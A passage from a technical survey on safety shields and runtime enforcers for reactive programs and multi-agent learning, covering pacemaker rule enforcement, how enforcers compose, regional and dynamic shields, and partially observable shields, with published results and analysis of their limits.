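Ehlers and colleagues translate the search for a supervisor into a problem in reactive synthesis, the field that shields come from. For a plant with *n* states and *m* controllable events, the translated problem has *n*(*m* + 2) states. The clamp and drill plant has nine states and four controllable events, so its translation has 54 states. *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis*, by Hausmann, Jha and Piterman, gives a more compact translation with a better bound on the running time.

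The translated goal requires that every reachable state have some continuation that leads to a marked state. This is weaker than requiring the plant to reach one. If a drone's marked state is "parcel delivered", a nonblocking supervisor may let the drone hover forever, as long as delivery remains possible. Because of this weaker requirement, a unique most permissive nonblocking supervisor exists, whereas there is no most permissive strategy for the rule that the drone must eventually deliver.

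The possible continuation may also depend on what the environment does, such as the wind dropping at the right moment, so a nonblocking supervisor doesn't guarantee delivery in all weather. The marking that turns shields into supervisors avoids this problem, because the agent's next action reaches a marked state however the environment behaves.

*Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, by Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues, translates modular problems without first combining all the components. The resulting supervisors need not be the most permissive, however, so one used as a shield could forbid many safe actions.

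The theory also assumes that events happen one at a time, but agents in a shared environment often act simultaneously. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a best solution may no longer exist when events can coincide or messages arrive late. For the two robots that must pick different numbers, either fixed assignment is safe, but no pair of local shields can safely allow both. A central shield can treat each joint action as a single event, but it must then again handle exponentially many joint actions.

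Since a supervisor can only forbid events, the theory fits masking shields better than replacing ones. If two masking shields conflict, the designer could add a coordinator instead of merging them. In the drone example, the coordinator would forbid going left in *s*₀ and leave both shields unchanged. If one rule later changed, the designer would only need to recompute that rule's shield and the coordinator.

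## Enforcing several properties on a running reactive program

A supervisor can forbid events but can't cause them. This isn't enough for a pacemaker, which harms the patient if it stops sending pulses. Runtime enforcement adds an enforcer, a component that rewrites the signals going into and out of a running program. The designer derives the enforcer from the properties, without the program's code or a model of its surroundings.

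### What happens in one tick

A synchronous program runs in ticks. In each tick it reads all its inputs, computes once and emits all its outputs. It can't pause or postpone an answer, so an enforcer has to finish its work within the same tick. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, present an enforcer for this setting. It edits signals in both directions, whereas a replacing shield edits only the outputs. In each tick, it does the following:

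1. It reads the input *x*. If at least one output would satisfy the property together with *x*, it passes *x* on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes an input *x′* for which such an output exists.
2. It runs the program on the result and reads the output *y*.
3. If *y* satisfies the property, it passes *y* on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes an output *y′* that does.
4. It releases the pair and updates the state of the safety automaton.

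Let σ be the sequence of input-output pairs that the enforcer has received, and E(σ) the sequence it has released. For a property φ, the main requirements are:

| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Soundness | E(σ) always satisfies φ |
| Transparency | If E(σ) followed by the new pair satisfies φ, the enforcer releases that pair unchanged |
| Instantaneity | E(σ) has exactly as many pairs as σ |
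| Causality | The enforcer settles the input before the program computes the output, then settles the output |

The enforcer also can't take back what it has already released. Transparency applies to the edited sequence, so even after correcting one pair, the enforcer must leave the next one unchanged if it fits the edited sequence so far.

The pacemaker is the main case study. It receives a signal when it senses a beat in the atria (the upper chambers of the heart) or the ventricles (the lower chambers), and it can send a pulse to either. In these rules, an "event" is a sensed beat or a pulse. Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, gives five rules:

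- P1: The pacemaker never sends an atrial and a ventricular pulse in the same tick.
- P2: A ventricular event follows every atrial event within a set time.
- P3: An atrial event follows every ventricular event within a set time.
- P4: After a ventricular event, the next one comes only after a minimum time.
- P5: After a ventricular event, the next one comes within a maximum time.

An attacker who reprograms the pacemaker to pace the heart too fast would violate P4, and one who switches off pacing would violate P2, P3 and P5. The enforcer would block the extra pulses in the first case and supply the missing ones in the second.

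### Which properties are enforceable

Pinisetty and colleagues prove that an enforcer for φ exists exactly when the safety automaton for φ meets this condition:

for every reachable state *q* other than the bad state, some pair (*x*, *y*) leads from *q* to a state that is not bad.

In a state that fails this test, the enforcer would violate soundness by releasing any pair and instantaneity by releasing none. For example, no enforcer can guarantee a property that allows anything in the first tick and nothing in the second.

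Transparency requires the enforcer to leave the signals unchanged as long as they satisfy φ, even if the next tick will make a violation unavoidable. A most permissive shield avoids this problem because it blocks every action that could lead out of the winning region.

Some properties become enforceable if the designer makes them stricter. The algorithm merges every dead end into the bad state, then repeats this for any new dead ends. If the initial state survives, the stricter property is enforceable. This resembles the removal of losing cells in the corridor example, but the enforcer needs only one safe pair in each state because it can edit the inputs too. If it could edit only outputs, it would need a safe output for every input:

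for every such *q* and every *x*, some *y* leads to a state that is not bad.

Editing an input changes only what the program receives. In one experiment, Pinisetty and colleagues require that the pacemaker never receive an atrial and a ventricular signal in the same tick. If both chambers beat at once, the enforcer can hide one signal, but the heart has still beaten irregularly. Rules about inputs are therefore useful against faulty or hacked sensors, but they can't make the environment safe.

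### When two enforceable properties conflict

To enforce two properties with a single enforcer, the designer builds the product of their safety automata. The product can contain dead ends even when neither automaton does.

Rules P2 and P4 show how. Suppose a ventricular event must come at most two ticks after an atrial event, and at least three ticks without a ventricular event must separate any two ventricular events. Each rule is enforceable on its own, because an enforcer can always satisfy P2 by sending a ventricular pulse and P4 by allowing no ventricular event. Together they can fail as follows:

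| Tick | Event | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ventricular | Satisfied | Forbids ventricular events in ticks 1 to 3 |
| 1 | Atrial | Requires a ventricular event by tick 3 | Satisfied |
| 2 | None | Can still wait one tick | Satisfied |
| 3 | No possible event satisfies both | Requires a ventricular event now | Forbids a ventricular event |

The signals satisfy both rules up to tick 2, so a transparent enforcer must leave them unchanged. At tick 3, every possible pair breaks one of the rules. The product state after tick 2 is a dead end, so the conjunction isn't enforceable as written.

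The algorithm removes this state. It then removes the state after tick 1, because every continuation from there that obeys P4 leads to the dead end. The stricter property forbids an atrial event in the tick right after a ventricular one. An atrial event in tick 2 is still allowed, because its deadline is tick 4, when P4 permits another ventricular event. If the sensor reports an atrial beat in tick 1, the enforcer now hides it from the pacemaker. Real pacemakers similarly ignore atrial signals for a set period after each ventricular event.

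### Why a second enforcer can undo the first

A designer can connect separate enforcers in series instead of building the product. Each enforcer then receives the signals edited by the previous one. As with shields that replace actions, a later edit may violate a property that an earlier enforcer had ensured.

Suppose P2 requires a ventricular event in a given tick, and the pacemaker has sensed no ventricular beat but sends both pulses. The program's output, written as (atrial, ventricular), is then (1,1). The enforcers use a variant described by Roop that substitutes the allowed value closest to the current one.

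| Order | After the first enforcer | After the second enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| P1, then P2 | (1,0) or (0,1) | (1,0) becomes (1,1), which violates P1; (0,1) stays |
| P2, then P1 | (1,1) | (1,0), which violates P2, or (0,1) |

If the P1 enforcer runs first, it may remove the ventricular pulse. The P2 enforcer then has to restore it, and the closest allowed value is the original (1,1). If the P2 enforcer runs first, it leaves (1,1) unchanged, and the P1 enforcer may then remove the pulse that P2 requires. Either order can fail, even though (0,1) satisfies both properties.

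Like shields, enforcers running in parallel can avoid this if a final step chooses only from the outputs they all allow. Here P1 allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), while P2 allows (0,1) and (1,1), so the only common output is (0,1). The enforcers can still reach a dead end, as in the example with P2 and P4, where they would have no common output at tick 3.

### When the order doesn't matter

*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2021) studies enforcers that may hold events back but never change them. Each enforcer releases the longest prefix of the events received so far that satisfies its property. The properties are regular, meaning a finite automaton can check them.

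Suppose one enforcer releases messages only in complete pairs, and a second only in complete groups of three. A single enforcer for both rules would release messages in groups of six. This is how many messages each design has released in total:

| Messages received | Pairs enforcer | Followed by the groups-of-three enforcer | Single enforcer for both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
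| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After four messages, the second enforcer releases three, which breaks the first rule. Reversing the order also fails, because after three messages the pairs enforcer would release two.

When two safety enforcers run in series, their order doesn't matter. A safety enforcer that can only hold events back releases everything up to the first violation of its property and nothing after it, so the pair stops at whichever violation comes first. The order also doesn't matter for two co-safety enforcers. A co-safety property, such as "the user has entered a password", stays satisfied once a run has satisfied it. Its enforcer releases nothing until then and everything afterwards, so the pair waits until both properties have been satisfied.

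If only one of the properties is a safety property, its enforcer should come first. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* proves that, for a safety property φ₁ and any regular property φ₂,

E_φ₂(E_φ₁(σ)) = E_φ₁∩φ₂(σ).

The reverse order can fail. Suppose φ₁ allows at most five messages and φ₂ requires complete groups of three. After six messages, the enforcer for φ₂ releases all six, and the enforcer for φ₁ then cuts them to five, which violates φ₂. In the correct order, the enforcer for φ₁ lets five through and the enforcer for φ₂ releases three, as a single enforcer for both properties would.

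The paper also considers two parallel designs. The first releases the part that both enforcers would release, and the second releases new events only when both enforcers would release everything received so far. These are the cases in which each design matches a single enforcer:

| Properties | In series | Parallel, releasing the common part | Parallel, releasing only when both release everything |
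|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety | Either order | Yes | Yes |
| Two co-safety | Either order | Yes | Yes |
| One safety, one other regular | Safety enforcer first | Not always | Yes |
| Any two regular | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The order of the enforcers still matters in a synchronous program. P1 and P2 are both safety properties, yet their enforcers failed in both orders. A holding enforcer avoids that conflict by releasing nothing after the first violation, which would stop a pacemaker completely. A synchronous enforcer has to substitute another output, which the next enforcer may reject.

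### Measured size and speed

Pinisetty and colleagues measured the run-time overhead of software enforcers on a 1 GHz embedded processor. They ran each program five times for 1,000 ticks with random inputs. These are some of the results:

| Program | Properties | Time per tick without enforcer | With enforcer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-input example | 1 | 1.00 µs | 1.37 µs | 37% |
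| Faulty heart model | 2 | 1.35 µs | 1.87 µs | 39% |
| Traffic light | 3 | 4.04 µs | 4.71 µs | 17% |
| Pacemaker | 2 | 7.30 µs | 8.32 µs | 14% |
| Heart model and pacemaker | 2 | 9.20 µs | 10.31 µs | 12% |

The percentage overhead falls for larger programs because they take longer to run. The absolute overhead rises from about 0.4 to 1.1 microseconds, which is still negligible for a heart that beats about once a second. The experiment used at most three properties per program, so it doesn't show how the overhead grows with more.

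Roop turned the pacemaker rules into hardware. An enforcer can override every signal, so a faulty or hacked one could be catastrophic. Hardware is harder to alter than software and easier to check. A model checker confirmed that no input could put the circuit into a bad state. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* had proposed this approach in 2019 and described custom circuits for individual patients.

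The size of the circuit depends on how the designer combines the rules. A logic element is the basic building block of the programmable chip.

| Enforcer | States | Timers | Transitions | Logic elements | Verification time | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | under 0.01 s | 8 ns |
| P2, P3, P4 or P5 alone | 3 | 1 | 5 | 158 | under 0.01 s | 90 to 120 ns |
| P1 to P4, compact policy | 5 | 2 | 13 | 335 | 0.06 s | 206 ns |
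| P1 to P4, full product | 9 | 3 | 84 | 494 | 0.06 s | 204 ns |
| P1 to P5, compact policy | 5 | 2 | 19 | 343 | 0.08 s | 206 ns |
| P1 to P5, full product | 17 | 4 | 304 | 761 | 12.6 s | not reported |

Adding the fifth rule to the full product increased its verification time about 200-fold. The compact policy for all five rules uses less than half as many logic elements as the product and two timers instead of four, but someone has to find a way to express the rules together.

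Five separate enforcers would need 8 + 4 × 158 = 640 logic elements, plus any logic to combine them. This is only slightly fewer than the full product needs, so splitting saves little space with five rules. In series, their minimum delays would add up to about 414 nanoseconds. In parallel, the delay would be only that of the slowest enforcer, 120 nanoseconds, plus the time for the final choice. At the low clock speed that Roop assumes to save power, a single enforcer takes 20 microseconds, which is still short enough for a pacemaker.

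### Adding rules as security patches

Separate enforcers become more attractive when the number of rules keeps growing. *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Panda, Baird and colleagues, 2023) treats new rules as security patches that an operator adds when new attacks emerge. In a drone swarm case study, the composed design's compile time, compiled size and execution time all grew linearly with the number of rules, while the single enforcer built from the full product suffered from state explosion.

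In *Scalable Security Enforcement for Cyber Physical Systems*, Baird, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran enforcers for many rules in parallel in hardware and tested them against attacks on a 3D printer. The number of logic elements and registers again grew linearly. The parallel design also allowed higher clock frequencies than existing serial designs, in which signals pass through one enforcer after another.

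These savings depend on not building the full product, which is where dead ends such as the one between P2 and P4 appear. An operator who adds a patch therefore needs another way to check that it is compatible with the existing rules. A default output that every rule always allows would prevent dead ends, as it does for shields, but a pacemaker has no such default because it must sometimes send a pulse and must sometimes withhold it.

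Industrial controllers face similar attacks. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2020) applies enforcement to controllers that an attacker has corrupted, and specifies the properties as regular expressions. Roop's group has also worked on protecting industrial control systems through their input/output modules, which connect a controller to its sensors and machines. An enforcer placed there can block a dangerous command even if the attacker controls the software that issued it.

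Enforcers can also protect private data. *Compositional Information Flow Monitoring for Reactive Programs* (McCall, Bichhawat and Jia, 2022) studies web and mobile applications built from components that users trust to different degrees. Most earlier systems used the same enforcement technique for the whole application. McCall, Bichhawat and Jia's framework lets designers combine different techniques through well-defined interfaces, and they prove that every combination they construct is secure.

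## Shields that each guard a region of the state space

A regional shield covers a fixed part of the state space and guards whichever agents are there, whereas a runtime enforcer stays attached to one program. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call the regional design "factored shielding".

### How an agent passes from one shield to the next

Each region has its own safety game, which includes two extra actions, "join" and "leave", for agents that cross the border. Any agent may enter any region, so the game has to cover every combination of agents up to a fixed maximum. This lets the designer synthesize all the shields in advance.

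At every time step the agents propose actions, and an algorithm works out in three stages what they actually do:

1. It assigns each agent to the shield for its current region. If an agent proposes to cross a border, the algorithm assigns it to both shields, passing the move to the old region's shield as "leave" and to the new region's shield as "join".
2. Each shield checks the joint action of the agents assigned to it. If that joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces one or more of the actions with a default action, such as staying in place.
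3. An agent crosses the border only if both shields approve. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Any agent whose action changes also receives a penalty, which teaches it to propose such actions less often.

The paper's example is a corridor of six cells in which two agents must not collide. Shield 1 guards cells 1 to 3 and shield 2 guards cells 4 to 6. The blue agent is in cell 3 and proposes to stay. The orange agent is in cell 4 and proposes to move left into cell 3.

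| | Shield 1 | Shield 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's action | stay | not assigned |
| Orange's action | join | leave |
| Decision | replaces "join" with "stay" | approves "leave" |

The two decisions about orange differ, so orange takes the default action and stays in cell 4. If blue moves left into cell 2 at the next step, shield 1 can approve orange's request, and orange moves into cell 3 as blue leaves it.

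The coordination stage needs every agent's position and proposed action, and must finish within the time step. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis argue that such a design is still centralized and that instantaneous communication is unrealistic in many environments.

### What makes a refused crossing safe

If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region safe. If an agent crosses and both shields allow it, both regions stay safe. Safety is harder to guarantee when an agent tries to leave a region and can't. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' safety argument then depends on the default action being safe where the agent is, and on the shield for that region already accounting for the agent staying.

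Suppose a green agent in cell 5 proposes to move into cell 4 just as orange tries to leave it. If shield 2 treated cell 4 as free, shield 1 could still block orange's move, and green would collide with orange. The game for shield 2 therefore assumes that an agent trying to leave may stay, so green has to wait until orange has gone.

The same precaution stops two agents from swapping places across a border. If blue proposes to move from cell 3 to cell 4 while orange proposes the reverse, each shield has to allow for the possibility that the departing agent may stay. Both shields therefore block the arriving agent, and neither agent moves.

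The old region's shield can also refuse an exit after the new region's shield has approved the entry. This case isn't discussed in the published proof. The refusal is harmless when the only rule is to avoid collisions, because an agent that fails to arrive can't hit anyone in the new region. But suppose a region contains a charger that at least one robot must always attend. That region's shield might let the attending robot leave because a second robot is about to enter, and the second robot might then fail to arrive. For such a rule, a shield has to handle refused entries as well as refused exits.

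A safe default action is easy to find on a grid, where an agent can stop at once, but harder to find for agents with momentum. In one simulation in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, "stay" means keeping the current velocity, so Xiao, Lyu and Dolan had to add a braking action. A fast agent still needs several steps to stop. A regional shield for such agents would have to decide about a crossing at least one braking distance before the border.

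Some default actions are safe only for a limited time. *Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility* (Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues, 2021) divides a city's airspace into overlapping sectors, each with its own controller. An air taxi that can't yet enter the next sector loiters in the overlap, but its battery limits how long it can wait. Neighbouring controllers therefore share a guarantee that the wait will last at most *T* steps, and each controller's synthesis problem includes that guarantee. If a route crosses three borders and *T* is 5, the aircraft needs enough spare energy for 15 steps of loitering.

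These limits can be impossible to meet. A sector that may hold at most *N* aircraft can guarantee quick entry only if it can also send aircraft onward quickly. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the limits by hand, and note that if synthesis fails with one set of limits, it may still succeed with another. In a simulation with closely linked sectors, aircraft in one sector had to wait for the next sector to clear, which in turn depended on the one after it.

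### Collisions and rewards with fixed regions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested regional shields on four grid maps with two agents each. Every shield guarded a block of 3 × 3 cells. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents take each other into account only where they have come into conflict. An agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for a collision.

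Both the central shield and the regional shields prevented all collisions. Without a shield, the average number of collisions in evaluation was between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on the map. These are the average rewards and numbers of steps after 1,000 training episodes:

| Map | Reward, no shield | Reward, central | Reward, regional | Steps, central | Steps, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
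| Pentagon | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

The paper describes the policies learned with the two designs as similar in quality. That fits the results on three of the maps, but on the MIT map agents with regional shields earned only about half as much reward. Waiting at borders explains little of this gap, because the agents took only 1.6 more steps on average and lost one point per step. No collisions occurred, so the other 34 points or so were probably lost to other penalties, such as those for hitting walls.

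Larger collision penalties could not replace a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty for agents that used a simpler learning algorithm, collisions continued on some maps. On the MIT and SUNY maps, the agents learned to avoid the penalty by no longer pursuing their targets.

A second experiment had four agents, too many for the central shield. The agents moved through an open space divided into steps of 0.1, and each shield guarded a block of 5 × 5 steps. In one task the agents' paths crossed, and in the other, called "antipodal", the agents had to get past each other to reach their targets. The agents learned with MADDPG, which trains their neural networks together but lets each agent act on its own observations.

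| Task | Collisions in 20,000 training episodes, no shield | With regional shields |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419 | 0 |

The shields made little difference to the reward in the crossing task. In the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned more reward but collided about seven times per ten episodes.

### Why agents wait at borders

Planning for refused exits slows agents that follow each other across a border. Suppose agents A, B and C are in cells 4, 5 and 6 of the corridor and all want to move three cells to the left. A central shield can let them move together, because each cell empties as the next agent enters it. Regional shields can't allow this at the border, because A may have to stay in cell 4.

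| Step | Positions of A, B and C, central shield | Positions of A, B and C, regional shields |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | done | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5 | done | 1, 2, 3 |

Each agent behind the first delays the group by one more step, so a queue of ten would arrive nine steps late. The delay grows with the number of borders that break up the queue. Xiao and colleagues criticize this waiting at borders.

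Moving the border wouldn't remove the delay. A larger region would let more of the queue move under a single shield, but the designer would have a larger game to solve. Xiao and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by changing the regions as the agents move.

### Merging and splitting shields

Their shields merge and split as agents meet and separate. Adalat and colleagues give interaction that is local in space as a suitable case for this approach. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

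1. It sorts the agents into groups, for example by position.
2. If a group is the same as before and its shield has not expired, it keeps that shield.
3. For every other group, it computes a new shield from the current states of all the agents in the group. This is how shields merge and split.
4. Each shield replaces unsafe actions, and the agents responsible receive a penalty.

With one shield for the whole queue, A, B and C can cross the former border together.

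Xiao and colleagues tested this on grid maps with four agents each. When the algorithm had a correct model of the environment, neither the dynamic shields nor the fixed regional ones allowed any collisions. The agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets and earned more reward.

A larger test used agents with momentum in an unbounded space, where the designers couldn't prepare fixed regional shields for every possible position. All the agents in this comparison used MADDPG, and their task was to spread out over a set of targets:

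| Agents | Dynamic shields, reward and collisions | Barrier functions, reward and collisions | Safety penalty only, reward and collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77, 0 | −75, 0 | −84, 1.3 |
| 8 | −112, 0 | −118, 0 | −119, 10.0 |
| 12 | −129, 0 | −138, 0 | −141, 38.2 |

The dynamic shields clearly outperformed a safety penalty. Their advantage over control barrier functions is less certain, because the nine-point difference with 12 agents is about as large as the variation between test runs.

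The limited lookahead of *k* steps is a weakness even when the model is correct, as the drone in the windy corridor with a wall in cell 6 shows. In cell 3, its full shield allows only moving back. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead allows more:

| Steps until the shield expires | Actions allowed in cell 3 |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | back |
| 2 | back, stay |
| 1 | back, stay, forward |

With one step left, moving forward looks safe because the drone will end up in cell 4 or 5, short of the wall. But in cell 5 every action may end in the wall, so a new shield computed there has no safe action to allow. A lookahead of three steps would be enough in this corridor if the system recomputed the shield at every step. But Xiao and colleagues' algorithm can keep a shield until it expires, so the lookahead shrinks with each step. Their safety proof covers each shield's lifetime but doesn't show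 that the next shield will start in a state from which it can keep the system safe.

The guarantee is even weaker if the algorithm has to learn the model. In another experiment, a small neural network learned to predict each agent's next position from its current position, velocity and action. The training data came from 300,000 roll-outs without a shield, so the agents could also collide while collecting it.

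With the learned model, the safety rate stayed above 90% and fell by at most 5% when the number of agents rose from four to eight. For the methods without shields, it fell by 10% in one task and 20% in the other. But if the rate is the share of steps without a collision, 90% means a collision in one step out of ten, which is far from a guarantee. Xiao and colleagues also removed the braking action for this experiment, so the result doesn't show how many of the collisions came from errors in the model. They acknowledge that such errors could weaken the guarantee.

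### Groups formed by proximity

Agents can also resolve conflicts without a shared shield for each group. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent an enforcer that can change only that agent's path. Two agents belong to the same communication group if they are within distance *d* of each other or are connected by a chain of agents with gaps of at most *d*. Members of a group share their planned moves for the next ℓ steps.

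The method works for local safety properties, which hold for the whole system whenever they hold within every group. Collision avoidance is an example if the communication range *d* is large enough. A range of one cell would be too short, because two agents with one empty cell between them could both step into that cell.

When the planned paths in a group conflict, the agents involved change their paths in order of priority, starting with the lowest. An agent's enforcer searches a graph whose nodes are cell-time pairs for a path that avoids the cells higher-priority agents will occupy at each time. In one example, a blue agent plans to move three cells left and a green agent three cells down, and both would reach the same cell after two steps. Blue has lower priority, so its enforcer sends it up and around the occupied cell, which takes five moves instead of three.

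When an agent can't find a safe path, for example because other agents surround it, the enforcer looks for the shortest route to a free cell, and every agent along that route moves one step to make room. Only the agent with the highest priority never has to give way.

Fixed priorities could keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Raju and colleagues therefore move an agent to the bottom of the order once it reaches its current goal, which ensures that every agent eventually gets the highest priority. Pairs of agents track this with simple flags, so the system needs no central record. With *n* agents and a lookahead of ℓ, the enforcers may keep an agent from its goal for at most *n*²ℓ steps. For 20 agents and a lookahead of 10, this bound is 4,000 steps, so it guarantees progress but allows long delays.

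The proofs also require that every agent can wait in its current cell and that the map stays connected if any single link between cells is removed. A map with a narrow dead-end corridor fails the second requirement.

Because the enforcers plan only when they detect a conflict, the computation doesn't grow with the map. With three agents and the same lookahead, planning took as long on a 50 × 50 grid as on a 5 × 5 one. For 20 agents on the larger grid with a lookahead of 10, the central game would have about 10¹⁸⁸ states, while each agent's search graph had 300. Resolving a collision took between 1.3 and 26 seconds in total. With 60 agents it took between 1.7 and 102 seconds, and took longest when all the agents interfered with each other. Robots that can pause may tolerate these delays, but fast-moving vehicles can't.

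### Regions under partial observation

All these designs work only if each agent's region is known. Carr and colleagues split the state space for a single agent that may not know its own position. Each region's submodel contains that region's states and the border states one step outside it. The border states are absorbing, meaning that once the agent reaches one, it stays there whatever it does. The next submodel covers what happens after the agent leaves the region.

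The shield for each submodel is computed with the method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020). In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives observations instead of the exact state. The method looks for a large winning region, but not necessarily the largest, so its shields may forbid some safe actions.

At run time, the agent keeps one belief support *B*, the set of all states it may be in. The part of *B* that lies in region *i* goes to that region's shield νᵢ. If the agent may be in either of two neighbouring quadrants, for example, each quadrant's shield receives only the possible states inside its own quadrant. The agent may then take any action in

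ν(*B*) = ν₁(*B* ∩ *S*₁) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(*B* ∩ *S*ₙ),

where *S*ᵢ is the set of states in region *i*. A shield whose region can't contain the agent should allow everything, because otherwise it would restrict an agent that is somewhere else.

Carr and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that no run obeying ν reaches an unsafe state, provided that the regions cover the whole state space and include the possible starting states. They prove this by induction. If the agent can't currently be in an unsafe state, every action ν allows leads only to states in some submodel whose shield has already excluded the unsafe ones.

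### A dead end just across the border

The theorem doesn't require that ν always allow an action, which can cause problems. Suppose region 1 has a single state *a*, where the agent can stay or go to *b*. Region 2 contains *b* and a trap, which is the only unsafe state, and every action in *b* leads to the trap.

| State | Shield 1 allows | Shield 2 allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | stay, go | everything | stay, go |
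| *b* | everything | nothing | nothing |

In the submodel for region 1, *b* is an absorbing border state and isn't itself unsafe, so shield 1 lets the agent enter it. Shield 2 doesn't restrict the agent until it reaches *b*, where the shield has no action to allow. The theorem still holds, because a run that obeys both shields ends if it reaches *b* and so never enters the trap. But a real agent can't end the run, and any action it takes from *b* leads into the trap.

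Melcer and colleagues' definition excludes such cases because it requires the system to be free of deadlock under its shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' design avoids the problem with join requests, since shield 2 would check the agent's entry beforehand and refuse it.

For tasks with a target, Carr and colleagues also extend a region's submodel backwards to include the states from which the agent can enter the region. This would solve the example, because shield 2 would then cover *a* and forbid going to *b*. But if region 1 has another state *c* between *a* and *b*, from which the agent can only move to *b*, the extended shield 2 covers *c* but not *a*. The agent can then still enter *c*, where it has no allowed action.

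A designer can close this gap by solving the regions repeatedly. Whenever a border state is losing in the next region, the designer marks it as unsafe in the previous region's submodel and solves that submodel again. This may make more border states losing, so the process continues until nothing changes. If the agent always knows its state, this gives the same winning region as a central game. However, the designer can no longer solve every region just once and in parallel.

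Uncertainty about the state creates another problem that this repair doesn't solve. Suppose the agent can't tell whether it is in a state of region 1 where only moving left is safe or a state of region 2 where only moving right is safe. Each shield allows an action for its own part of the belief support, but no action is allowed by both. The designer therefore also has to check belief supports that contain states from more than one region.

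### How much larger the solvable problems become

Carr and colleagues report that their method makes shields possible in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than before. They compared it with solving the whole model at once in four environments:

- In Obstacle, an agent that can't see its position has to get through a maze with traps.
- In Refuel, a rover with noisy sensors has to cross a map without running out of energy.
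- In Evade, an agent with limited vision has to escape from a faster robot.
- In Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the map.

They split the first two into quadrants. In the other two, they split by the quadrants of both the agent and the robot, which gives 16 submodels. A computation timed out after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. These are the results for the larger versions, with the size of the grid in brackets:

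| Environment | States, whole | Time, whole | States, submodel | Total time, submodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle (16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle (20) | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel (10) | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel (16) | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade (8) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
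| Evade (10) | 16,391 | timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade (16) | timed out | timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept (10) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept (16) | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

These figures don't show a hundredfold gain in size within any one environment. The largest Obstacle model solved in parts has 1.6 times as many states as the largest one solved whole. The ratio is 3.8 for Refuel and 5.1 for Intercept. The full size of the largest Evade model is unknown, but if none of its 16 submodels has more than 14,501 states, it has at most 232,016, about 22 times as many as the largest Evade model solved whole.

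The gain in time can be larger. Refuel (16) took 860 seconds when split into parts and more than 100,000 seconds when solved whole, so splitting was over 100 times faster. For the problems in the table that both methods solved, splitting was about 4 to 11 times faster. On the smallest maze, which has 37 states, splitting was slower, taking two seconds instead of one.

Splitting helps because smaller models have far fewer possible belief supports. Splitting an Obstacle maze with 65 states produced submodels of 37 states, which cuts the number of possible belief supports by a factor of 2²⁸, or about 270 million. However, the agent can never reach most of these belief supports, and the computing time fell only from 18 seconds to 5.

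In the learning experiments, both kinds of shield prevented every violation:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Central | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Regional | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

Agents with regional shields reached the goal less often while learning, and in small environments they needed slightly more data. After training, they did as well as agents with a central shield. In the environments too large for a central shield, they did much better than unshielded agents.

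ElSayed-Aly et al. and Carr et al. both drew their regions by hand. Carr et al. suggest treating the model as a graph and using a clustering algorithm to cut it where few transitions connect the parts. Such borders would leave fewer entry states to check for dead ends and, on a map with several agents, would tend to reduce the number of crossings where agents may have to wait.

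## Cutting a central shield into one shield per agent

A regional shield still needs the position and proposed action of every agent in its region. To avoid this communication, a designer can compute a central shield and then cut it into one local shield per agent. All the coordination then takes place before the agents start.

### Why independent permissions form a rectangle

A local shield gives agent *i* a non-empty set *R*ᵢ of allowed actions. Without communication, each agent may pick anything in its set, whatever the others pick. The joint actions that can occur are therefore all the combinations in

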